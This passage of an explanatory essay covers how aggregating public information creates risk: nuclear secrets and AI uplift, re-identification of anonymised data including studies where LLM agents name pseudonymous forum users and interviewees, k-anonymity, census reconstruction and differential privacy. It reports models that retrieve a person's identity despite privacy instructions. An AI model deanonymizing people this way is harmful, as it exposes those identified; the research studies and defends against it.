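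A harmless example shows where the two positions differ. Suppose a town buried a time capsule and forgot where. Its archive holds 40 public records, and three of them reveal the location, but only when all three are read together. There are 9,880 possible combinations of three records, so if each takes an hour to check, a newcomer who works 2,000 hours a year needs almost five years to check them all. A local historian who can immediately rule out 30 records has only 120 combinations to check, which takes three weeks. Someone told which three records to read needs an hour.

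Every fact in the note was already public. Measured as mutual information, the note adds nothing to the archive, because the 40 records already determine the location. But that measure assumes a reader who can draw every possible inference without effort. For real readers, the note could save the newcomer up to five years and the historian up to three weeks. So Warren could be right that the article would help someone, even if the defendants were right that nothing secret was left.

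Warren's position also has a weakness, because saving time on one step may not bring the result any closer. Suppose a country needs three years to design a bomb and six years to produce the plutonium, and starts both at once. A finished design on the first day would save it a great deal of work, but the bomb would be ready no sooner. His argument is stronger for a country that already has fission bombs and a large weapons industry and lacks only the concept behind the hydrogen bomb. Judging information by the time it saves, without considering which step is holding a country back, would also mean condemning good textbooks and helpful librarians.

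The Nth Country Experiment at Livermore had one team and no comparison group, so its result does not show how much faster the physicists would have worked with a knowledgeable helper. Researchers have since tried to measure this difference, called uplift, in tests of language models.

### A source that answers on demand

Officials could read Morland's article before publication and mark the passages they objected to. A source that answers questions on demand never produces a finished text for them to review, and it can adapt each answer to what the user has not understood. Its contribution depends on how much of the assembler's work it takes over. If it only looks up facts, the user must still ask the right questions, which Warren considered a large part of Morland's achievement. If it also chooses what is relevant and corrects mistakes, it gives the user the same help that the note gives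 the newcomer in the archive.

Livermore's written-only rule reflected the fact that confirmation matters too. A reply of "yes, that's right" may contain no new technical fact, but it can save someone months of pursuing the alternatives. Confirmation is only useful from a source that knows the answer. An assistant trained on public text has no secret test results to check a design against, and it may endorse a wrong one.

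Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, applies a version of the defendants' argument to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Khlaaf says a filter to stop Claude from revealing nuclear secrets is pointless if Claude never had access to them. This objection is strong when the missing knowledge is in classified test data, but weaker when the missing step is assembling unclassified information, since Morland had no access to classified documents either.

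AI companies have mostly acted on the view that assembling harmless information can create danger. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that several added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. For nuclear weapons, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American stockpile, to build the filter that Khlaaf criticises. The agency's staff had first spent a year probing Claude for dangerous answers. *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 2025) reports that the filter, using indicators the agency had developed, was 96% accurate in testing at identifying conversations likely to cause harm. That figure measures how well the filter sorts conversations,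 not how much closer to a weapon any of them would have brought the user.

Zhang and Henderson think a court could well treat a model's synthesis of public nuclear information as Restricted Data, and they want the government to publish clear thresholds for when such a synthesis qualifies. They also doubt that restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can use models capable of reconstructing nuclear secrets, and suggest intervening at a later stage. Wilson recounts that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer similarly favoured controlling nuclear materials more than the knowledge in documents soon after the Second World War. Controlling materials works for a weapon whose builder must first obtain plutonium or something equally scarce, but it offers little protection against a harm that needs only common materials.

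## Naming people in anonymised records

Someone can put a name back on an anonymised record by matching it to a readily available list that includes names and shares a few details with the record. In the 1990s, the agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers a copy of its hospital data on about 135,000 employees and family members, and sold another copy to industry. The agency had removed the names and believed the patients were anonymous, but each record still included a postcode, birth date and sex.

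Latanya Sweeney, then a computer science student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived. The list gave each voter's name with the same three details, birth date, sex and postcode. Sweeney recounts in *k-anonymity* (2002) that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three who lived in his postcode. She could therefore use those details to identify his hospital record.

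Statisticians use the term quasi-identifiers for attributes that don't name anyone but can single a person out in combination. An attribute helps identify someone only if somebody can also find it elsewhere next to a name, so which attributes count as quasi-identifiers depends on what auxiliary information exists.

In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, Barth-Jones (2012) argues that the case was unusual. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996. Local television showed the footage repeatedly, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis, so anyone could have recognised the record without a voter list. The list also covered only 54,805 of roughly 99,000 residents, so an unlisted man might have shared Weld's birth date and postcode. Barth-Jones starts from the 174 men aged 50 in that postcode and estimates a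 62% chance that Weld was the only match.

That figure is probably too low, because it treats all 174 men as possible matches when the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. About 35% of the city's adults were not on the list. At that rate, about 60 of the men were unlisted, and the chance that none of them shared Weld's birth date was about 85%. Barth-Jones is still right that a unique match in an incomplete list can be the wrong person.

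### How many people three facts single out

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used the 1990 census to estimate that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) had a combination of five-digit postcode, birth date and sex that probably nobody else shared. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, estimated 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000.

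Golle could not explain the gap because he lacked details of the earlier method, but the counting rule in Sweeney's paper probably accounts for much of it. For each postcode and age band, Sweeney compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. People aged 19 to 24 have 4,380 combinations (365 days, six years, two sexes). If a postcode had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, the rule counted all of them as unique. But birthdays fall at random, so some residents share a combination. With exactly 4,380 residents, only about 37% would have a combination to themselves. The 63% figure is the better estimate because Golle calculated how often people would share a birth date by chance.

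A unique record also can't always be matched to a name. In 2013 Sweeney's team tried to name volunteers who had published their DNA through the Personal Genome Project. Schneier's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that about 579 of the 1,130 volunteers had given all three details, and that the team named 241 of them, or 42%, using voter lists and other public records. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. Incomplete lists therefore protected many people, as Barth-Jones would expect, but produced few false matches. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* calls Sweeney's work important but says it does not discredit removing identifiers in general. The volunteers had left in their full birth dates and postcodes, which a careful publisher would have made less precise.

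### The arithmetic in bits

Each bit of information halves the number of candidates. Singling out one person among 248,418,140, the population in Sweeney's data, takes log₂(248,418,140), or about 27.9 halvings. The three attributes can supply more than that:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 365 × 76 = 27,740 | 14.8 |
| Five-digit postcode | 29,343 | 14.8 |
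| Sex | 2 | 1.0 |
| All three | about 1.63 billion | 30.6 |

The 76 is Sweeney's assumed lifetime in years. There are between six and seven combinations per person, a surplus of 2.7 bits.

These are maximums, reached only if every value is equally common. Suppose a town has four postcodes. If each holds a quarter of the residents, learning someone's postcode supplies two bits. If one holds half the residents, another a quarter and the other two an eighth each, the postcode supplies one bit for half of the people, two for a quarter and three for the rest, an average of 1.75. The average is lower because more people live in the crowded postcodes, where they are harder to single out.

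The attributes are also correlated. In the postcode of a New York university campus, 4,666 of the 5,418 residents were aged 19 to 24. Anyone who knows a person lives there can already guess their age, so the birth date adds less information than it would elsewhere. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook calculates a total of 29.7 bits but warns that the calculation assumes several times that the attributes are independent.

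If 248 million people were scattered evenly at random over 1.63 billion combinations, about 86% would have a combination to themselves, and the rest would share one by chance. Golle's figure for the same census is only 61%, because real people are distributed unevenly.

Despite these corrections, the sum is useful to a publisher. Replacing the full birth date with the year removes up to log₂(365), or 8.5 bits, which leaves about 22 of the 28 bits an attacker needs. Golle found that postcode, sex and year of birth single out only 0.2% of Americans. The bits from these attributes add up closely enough that a publisher can use a running total to estimate the risk, provided they know which attributes an attacker will have.

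### Films, phone locations and fifteen attributes

Behaviour can single people out, just as demographics can. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings by about 500,000 unnamed subscribers for a competition to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Narayanan and Shmatikov asked how much somebody would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their method compared the known ratings and dates with every record, gave more weight to rarely rated films, and accepted the best match only if it was clearly better than the second best. Eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to uniquely identify 99% of records.

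Rarely rated films get more weight because they narrow the search more. Finding one record among 500,000 takes about 19 bits of information. Knowing that someone rated a film supplies one bit if half the subscribers rated it, but about ten bits if only one in 1,000 did, so two obscure films may be enough to find the record.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the data with public reviews on the film site IMDb and reported two matches among a few dozen users. This part of the work is weaker because nobody could confirm the matches. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that earlier attacks on real data relied on manual checks or guesswork. The matching method itself still works well. It is the older method that Ko and colleagues compared with their AI agents, and in those pools of 1,000 subscribers it found more than 98% of records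 using eight films and about 91% using four.

De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues did a similar test with phone records in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013). Their data covered 1.5 million people over 15 months, and each point gave the hour and the nearest phone antenna. They drew a few points at random from one person's record and checked whether anybody else's record contained them all. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people. Making the times and places less precise reduced that share only slowly.

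The study named nobody, however, and it took the four points from the phone records, so they always matched. A real attacker would have to learn from another source where a person was on four occasions. A colleague might easily know this, but a stranger using another company's data might have to deal with errors and gaps. The 95% figure also applies only to the 1.5 million people in the dataset, so someone outside it could fit the same four points.

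In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019), Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye addressed this problem of missing people by fitting a statistical model to a sample of a population and using it to estimate how likely a match was to be the right person. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. The risk is much lower with three attributes. ExpressVPN's *Anonymized demographic data can still be used to identify you* reports that the researchers' online form gave a 54% chance of a correct match for a man born on a particular day in 1990 and living in one Cambridge postcode.

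This partly answers Barth-Jones, because it replaces the assumption of a complete list with a probability. But the 99.98% figure assumes that the attacker already has all 15 attributes and that they match the dataset. Barth-Jones points out that people move, records contain errors and organisations code the same fact differently, and that each resulting mismatch protects someone from being identified.

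### Authors of pseudonymous text

The classical methods need records with dates, places or ratings in fixed columns. Someone who writes under a pseudonym leaves clues throughout ordinary prose, and a skilled investigator used to need hours to collect them. In 2025 a system of language models called AutoProfiler inferred personal attributes from pseudonymous posts with 85% to 92% accuracy. But its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to connect a profile with a person, as Lermen and colleagues note.

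Lermen and colleagues automated both steps. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links from the summaries, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

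They also started from LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The system found 45.1% of the accounts with its confidence cut-off set so that 99% of its answers were right. A version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

Another of their experiments shows that people become easier to identify as they reveal more. They split Reddit users' film discussions between two sets of forums and tried to match the halves. With 90% of its matches correct, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. These results may overstate the risk to people who are trying to stay anonymous, because the Hacker News users had published the link to their real names, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would.

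Ko and colleagues tested whether an agent could identify people from search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. From about 1.6 million long histories with some sign of location, they chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests, after excluding those in which people searched for their own names. In ten of the 40 cases, the agent proposed an identity that the researchers could corroborate. Because they had picked promising histories, the result is weak evidence about the average user. A less selective test, on 30 ChatGPT conversations with personal content, produced one identification.

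Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built a larger test with known answers. They generated 822 interviews about using AI at work, each based on public details of a real person who had taken questions on Reddit. They removed the names and told 15 model configurations to identify the interviewee. The five best succeeded in 47.0% to 48.3% of cases. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified 15% to 28% without searching the web. The auxiliary information about these people was already in the models from training, so blocking web search would not have protected them.

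A model's stated confidence also helps an attacker discard wrong guesses. Among the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct. When Wen and Li kept only the names the models marked as high confidence, the range rose to 89% to 97%.

They then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved:

| Defence | Average share identified |
|---|---|
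| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar terms | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Masking achieved little because a job, a project and a period of time can identify someone without a proper name. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews. False details worked better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors, and falsifying an interview also makes it less useful for research.

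The instruction gave the lowest average, but it mostly changed what the models wrote in their answers. In 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it, and 58% still described the person in detail. Instructions can also interfere with legitimate work. In Ko and colleagues' tests with a named target, a privacy instruction cut Claude 4.5's identifications from 98% to 3%, but its score on the task fell from 0.99 to 0.45. GPT-5's score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the instruction out.

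Most real interviews are harder to trace than Wen and Li's. Anthropic has published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, and Wen and Li verified matches for 43 of them, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53 matches, including cases where the evidence pointed to a small group such as the co-authors of a paper. Without the true identities, nobody can say how many of these matches are right or how many people the agents missed.

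### k-anonymity

Sweeney proposed a threshold that a publisher can check before releasing a table. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values appears at least k times, so that each record matches at least k−1 others. The publisher chooses k, then makes the data coarser until the table passes, for example by replacing birth dates with years or shortening the postcodes 02138 and 02139 to 0213*. This can work well. Golle found that with only postcode, sex and year of birth, 90% of Americans under 50 share their details with at least 39 others.

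Few aggregation thresholds are this precise. The number is set in advance, and two people who check the same table will agree on whether it passes. But the publisher must first list the quasi-identifiers, and Sweeney conceded that a publisher cannot always know what each recipient knows. In an interview or a forum post, almost any phrase could be a quasi-identifier.

The rule also counts records in one release at a time. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, illustrate the consequence with two invented hospitals in the same city. The first publishes a table with k = 4 and the second a table with k = 6. These are three of the groups in them:

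| Release | Group | Conditions listed |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | Under 30, postcode 130** | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (2) |
| First hospital | In their thirties, postcode 130** | Cancer (4) |
| Second hospital | Under 35, postcode 130** | AIDS, tuberculosis (2), flu, cancer (2) |

Alice is 28 and lives in postcode 13012, and her employer knows that she recently visited both hospitals with the same complaint. Four records in the first table could be hers, and six in the second. AIDS is the only condition in both groups, so the employer learns her diagnosis even though each hospital had met its threshold.

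The first table alone exposes the diagnosis of the patients in their thirties. Four records match each of them, as the rule requires, but all four list cancer. A neighbour who knows that a 35-year-old went to that hospital learns the diagnosis without working out which record is whose. k-anonymity limits how precisely someone can locate a record, but it does not require the matching records to differ in the attribute people want to keep secret.

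Ganta and colleagues measured the first failure on two sets of census data, treating occupation as the secret. From each set they drew two overlapping samples that had 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately. With k = 5, comparing the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the first dataset and about 60% in the second. It narrowed the occupation to four possibilities or fewer for more than 60% in the first and about 95% in the second. The second dataset had 247 occupations and the first had only 14, so two groups in the second were less likely to share several occupations by chance.

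A larger k reduced the damage, as did stricter rules such as l-diversity, which requires varied secret values within each group. But two varied groups can still share only one value, as Alice's did, and the stricter rules made the data much less detailed. In the dataset with 247 occupations, the average group grew from 45 people under k-anonymity with k = 10 to almost 450 when Ganta and colleagues added l-diversity.

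They do not call this a flaw in the schemes, whose designers never meant them to cover independent releases. Sweeney had already noticed the same problem in government declassification. When the Departments of Defense and Energy release different parts of a record about a joint project, a reader may be able to reconstruct the whole record. Counting across releases would require the same endless review of other people's data that OMB asks of agencies. Ganta and colleagues prove that differential privacy, which limits how much published results can depend on any one person's data, keeps its guarantee without such a review.

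## The United States census and the privacy budget

The two hospitals exposed Alice's diagnosis because neither accounted for what the other had published. The US Census Bureau holds the data and publishes the tables itself, so it could set one limit for many releases. It did so for the 2020 census, after its staff found that they could reconstruct records of individual people from the published 2010 tables.

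### Rebuilding a database from sums

Suppose a database records whether each of four people is in debt. Users can't ask about a single person, but they can ask how many people in any group of three are in debt.

| Group | Number in debt |
|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal | 2 |
| Ann, Ben, Dee | 1 |
| Ann, Cal, Dee | 2 |
| Ben, Cal, Dee | 1 |

No single answer shows whether a particular person is in debt. But the four answers add up to six, and each person appears in three groups, so two people are in debt. The answer for the group without Dee is two, so Dee is not in debt. By the same reasoning, neither is Ben, so the two people in debt are Ann and Cal.

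Now suppose that each answer might be wrong by one in either direction. Ten of the 16 possible combinations of debtors would then fit the table, and each person is in debt in some of the ten and not in others. But Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* that small errors do not protect people in a large database. They modelled a database as n secret bits, one per person, and each question as a request for the sum of some of the bits. Unless the errors are at least on the order of √n, someone who asks enough questions can efficiently rebuild most of the database. For 10,000 people √n is 100, so counts that are wrong by two or three would not protect them.

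### Reconstructing the 2010 census

Abowd and Hawes (2022) recount in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* that in 1970 the Census Bureau protected people in small areas by withholding any table that covered fewer than five households. Users disliked the gaps, and the Bureau realised that withholding tables did not fully protect people. From 1990 it relied on swapping, which exchanges the records of some households with those of similar households nearby.

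In 2010 the Census Bureau restricted the release of individual records much more than the release of tables. It released samples of individual records only for areas with at least 100,000 people, but it published tables for single census blocks, some of which had one resident. It published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, or almost 500 per person, counting the zeros in empty tables.

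Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tried to recover individual records from 34 of the 180 sets of tables. For some blocks, this could be done without software. In one block in Yankton, South Dakota, three tables together reproduced the record of the only resident. The first showed that one person lived there and was White, the second that this person was male and aged 25 to 29, and the third that he was not Hispanic.

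For larger blocks, researchers treated every published count as an equation and had a computer search for sets of records that satisfied them all. In a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set did. In that set, 12 of the 16 residents were Black, and the only man aged 67 to 69 was White. Anyone who knew his name, address, sex and age could therefore learn the race and ethnicity in his census record.

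They also calculated how much two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, there was only one solution, so an attacker could know it was right without seeing any confidential data. An earlier attempt had left out two tables on race and found a unique solution for about 83 million people, so adding those tables exposed another 14 million.

A unique solution matches the file the Bureau used to make its tables, and that file already included the swaps. Abowd and Hawes report that agreement with the original census responses was 91.8% overall. It was 74.0% in blocks with fewer than ten people, where the Bureau had concentrated its swapping, and 93.0% in blocks with 10 to 49.

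The reconstructed records had no names, so an attacker would still need a list of people's names, addresses, ages and sexes. To test the worst case, the Bureau used the names and addresses in its own confidential file. *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) reports about 180 million confirmed identifications, or 58% of the population.

### Whether guessing does as well

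Population researchers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Bureau had not checked how many matches would occur by chance. They compared this omission to running a clinical trial without a control group. They simulated random guesses and concluded that chance would produce most of the Bureau's matches. Ruggles added that an attacker who noticed how many of the records were wrong would give up.

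Guessing works well because neighbours are often alike. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* tests a simple rule that assumes everyone on a block belongs to its majority race. If 29 of a block's 30 residents are White, the rule is right for 97% of them. It exposes nobody's record, because it uses only block statistics, which the Bureau publishes so that people can learn what a neighbourhood is like.

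In the Bureau's reply, Abowd, Adams and colleagues looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block, in blocks that had been perfectly reconstructed. An attacker could infer the census response of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy, whereas guessing the most common combination on the block would be wrong for all of them.

This rebuts the claim that reconstruction is no better than guessing, but it also makes the 58% figure a poor measure of the damage. Most of those 180 million people resemble their neighbours, and the 3.4 million are about 1% of the population. The experiment covered only age, sex, race and ethnicity. Abowd, Adams and colleagues did not try to reconstruct households, though they point out that people may care more about other census answers, such as whether a child is adopted.

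Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, separately argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. The later calculation refutes this for the 97 million people in blocks with a unique solution. For everyone else the objection partly holds, but the possible solutions differ little, and at most 20.1% of the records nationwide could vary.

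### Differential privacy

For 2020 the Bureau replaced swapping with differential privacy. k-anonymity is a property of a finished table, but differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces it. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, give the definition:

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ

- x is the dataset, and x′ is the same dataset with one person's record changed in any way.
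- M is the procedure that turns a dataset into published results, using random noise.
- E is any set of possible results, such as "a count above 40".
- P is the probability of getting a result in E, given the noise.
- ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and e is the constant 2.718. If ε and δ are both zero, the results do not depend on anybody's record.
- δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceeding the limit. It is zero in the strictest version.

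The inequality must hold for every possible x, x′ and E, so whatever one person's record contains, it can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from the tiny allowance.

For example, suppose 40 people in a town have a certain illness, or 41 if Alice has it. The statistical office adds a random whole number to the count, chosen so that each step further from zero is e^ε times less likely, and publishes 43. The number added was +3 if Alice is healthy and +2 if she is ill, so the published result is e^ε times as likely if she is ill. With ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.105, and a reader who thought Alice had a 50% chance of being ill should now put it at 52.5%. With ε = 1 it would be 73%.

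This limit holds whatever else the reader knows. A neighbour who knows the health of everyone in town except Alice can learn no more about her from the published number than the limit allows. But the definition doesn't prevent every harmful inference. Readers could still work out Terry Gross's height, because the published average did not include her record.

### Ten releases and one budget

If an office publishes several results and uses fresh noise for each, the epsilons add up. This rule is called basic composition. Two results with an epsilon of 0.1 each have a combined epsilon of 0.2, because the probabilities multiply and e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2. The rule still holds if somebody reads the first result before choosing the next question.

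Suppose the office sets a total of ε = 1 for ten tables and gives each 0.1. One table can change the odds about Alice by a factor of at most 1.105. These factors multiply, so all ten tables together can change the odds by a factor of at most e^1, or about 2.718. A reader who started at 50% can therefore end up at no more than 73%, however they combine the tables. The office can then publish an eleventh table only by raising the total.

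The noise described above makes counts less accurate. A count is typically off by about 1.4 if it gets the whole budget and by about 14 if it gets a tenth. An error of 14 hardly matters in a town of 20,000, but it is large for a census block, which had 29 residents on average in 2010. The office could instead give 0.55 of the budget to the most important table, whose counts would then be off by about 2.5, but the other nine tables would get 0.05 each and their counts would be off by about 28.

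This addition works even for complementary pieces such as the two coins. Differential privacy measures how much the published result depends on the way a coin landed, rather than how much that coin alone reveals about the secret, which is nothing. If the office publishes the coin exactly, the opposite landing would always have changed the result, so no finite ε is large enough to cover it. The privacy loss from the first coin is therefore counted before anyone has seen the second.

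### Choosing the total for 2020

The first detailed data from the 2020 census were the counts that states use to redraw voting districts. The U.S. Census Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee set the total privacy-loss budget for these counts on June 8, 2021, before the final run. The Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021) gives the total as ε = 19.61. The Bureau's earlier test settings are in *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021).

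| Setting | People | Housing units | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier development setting | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 test data | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The total rose because users complained about accuracy. The Bureau had run trial versions of the system on 2010 data so that users could compare the results with the published counts. Some found that the April version had become less accurate for tribal areas, and that its errors differed between large and small places and between racially mixed and uniform ones. Others wanted better figures for towns and for occupied housing. The committee raised the budget and allocated most of the increase to population totals and to race and ethnicity, for areas larger than a block. It refused a request for nearly perfect block counts because they would have left the system unable to protect anybody.

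The committee therefore set the limit on privacy loss according to how accurate the data had to be, not by estimating how much disclosure would be harmful. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues write that it generally looked for the smallest privacy loss that still made the data useful enough. This is a legitimate way to set a limit, but it does not establish that the limit is safe.

The privacy budget of 19.61 is also very large. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, under the formula alone a reader could go from even chances to near certainty about someone. This worst case assumes that the reader can use the whole budget against one person, but the Bureau had divided it among many questions and levels of geography. Tests by Abowd, Adams and colleagues provide better evidence of protection. They found that the 2020 system defended against attacks based on reconstruction, while the alternatives, withholding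 tables or swapping more households, either failed to protect people or damaged the redistricting data too much. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the effects on redistricting, still called the system's overall guarantees "poorly understood".

The budget did not cover every published figure, either. PRB's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census* explains that the Bureau published state populations and the number of housing units on each block without noise, and left them out of the accounting. In October 2022, the Bureau allocated more ε for a second, more detailed set of tables. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census DHC* reports that settings already fixed for the redistricting data limited how much the Bureau could improve the age data for people in shared accommodation such as dormitories.

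Complaints continued after publication. The Bureau added noise to people and housing separately, so some areas appeared to have more occupied households than people. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) called confidentiality an important but "not overriding" objective, since many small governments have no other reliable source of data. Alabama had sued to stop the new method, but the case was dropped, and states used the noisy counts to draw their districts.

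### The ban on noise in 2026

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned the method. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), forbids adding random values to any new statistical product from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead publish less detail, for example by rounding or grouping ages, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping. Data already published, including the 2020 census, stay as they are.

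In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a department spokesperson said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but did not give examples when NPR asked. John Abowd, who led the move to differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, predicted in the same report that most political mapmakers would find the 2030 redistricting data unusable. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users expects less privacy, less usable data or both, and reports that data from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey, have been delayed indefinitely. The Bureau plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027, and a later administration could still revoke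 the order before the census.

The law on confidentiality has not changed. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) summarises a discussion in which the Bureau's acting director said the law still prohibits publishing data that could be used to re-identify people, including by reconstruction. Panelists added that the acceptable level of risk is a policy decision and that the Bureau will assess risks case by case.

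The ban therefore removes the privacy budget as well as the noise. An exact count has no finite ε, even when it covers a large area, so the privacy losses from separate tables can't be added up to a finite total. The Bureau can still run its own reconstruction attack on a planned set of tables to see what it recovers. But this tests only that attack, with the auxiliary information it uses, and the Bureau has to repeat the test for every new table.

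### Refusals that reveal the answer

An agency that doesn't add noise can try to protect a sensitive figure by withholding it. But if the decision to withhold depends on the figure, the refusal can reveal what the figure is.

Suppose three colleagues, Ann, Ben and Cal, earn different salaries. A database will report the highest salary in a group unless the true answer would expose one person's pay. Someone asks about all three and gets $90,000, then asks about Ann and Ben only. If one of them earns $90,000, the database can safely repeat that figure, because it does not show which of the two it is. If Cal earns it, the answer would be lower and would expose Cal's salary, so the database refuses. Because it refuses only in that case, the refusal reveals that Cal earns $90,000.

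To avoid this, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that the database decide whether to refuse based only on the questions and its earlier answers, without using the salaries it has not yet revealed. It would then refuse the second question whoever earned the $90,000, because on the evidence so far it might be Cal. The person asking could have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it. The disadvantage is that the database also refuses when the true answer would have been harmless. The government's blanket refusal in *Halkin* had a similar drawback.

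Readers can also sometimes work out figures withheld from a published table. If the table gives a total and all but two of the figures that make it up, a reader who knows one of the two can calculate the other. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues warn that one known figure can reveal much of what a table withholds, and that this figure may become public years after the agency publishes the table.

### What made a budget possible

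The Bureau could enforce a limit on total privacy loss because it alone held the census responses and decided what to publish from them. If two agencies hold data on the same people and each publishes statistics with a privacy loss of ε = 1, the combined loss can reach 2, and nobody has the authority to limit it.

The law also gave the Census Bureau a clear definition of what to keep secret, namely what each person or household reported. The Bureau could therefore ask how much the results would change if one record were different. The intelligence agency could not begin a similar analysis of its telephone book until somebody decided what secret needed protecting.

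A single privacy budget covered all readers. Because the tables are public, the Bureau assumed that anyone might combine all of them. The budget therefore already accounted for readers who shared what they learned, and the Bureau did not need to track who had read what. The budget also did not reset after a month or a year, because published tables remain available.

Finally, most users of census data could tolerate some noise. A planner can work with a town population of 20,014 when the true figure is 20,000. Many instructions, however, are useless if one step is wrong, which is an obstacle to any equivalent limit on answers from language models.

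## Numerical limits in law on location records, cash deposits and DNA orders

The Census Bureau could add up privacy losses because differential privacy provides a unit for measuring them. Judges and legislators have tried to limit accumulation with simpler units. Three American rules count the days of phone location records that police obtain, the dollars in cash that people deposit and the letters of DNA that laboratories order.

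| | Phone location records, 2018 to June 2026 | Cash | DNA, 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Days of records | Dollars in notes and coins | Letters in a DNA sequence |
| For whom | One person's phone | One customer at one bank | One order at one supplier |
| Window | The period police ask for | One business day | The single order |
| Level | Seven days, with shorter periods left open | More than $10,000 | 50 or more |
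| What follows | Police generally need a warrant | The bank reports to the Treasury | The supplier screens the order |

### Days of location records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant from a judge to search for evidence, but they don't need one for actions that don't count as a search. Courts traditionally judged each step of an investigation separately. Following a car on public roads was not a search, because anyone could have watched it go by.

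*United States v. Jones* (2012) challenged this approach. Police had attached a GPS tracker to a car used by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine, and recorded its movements for 28 days. Judge Sentelle's argument that zero-value parts add up to zero came from this case. The Supreme Court ruled for Jones on the narrow ground that attaching the device was a physical intrusion. But five justices joined opinions sympathetic to the mosaic theory, which *A Shattered Looking Glass* defines as the view that people can reasonably expect privacy in a quantity of information even if they cannot expect it in the individual parts. Justice Alito wrote that four weeks was surely too long, but did not say on which day the tracking had become a search.

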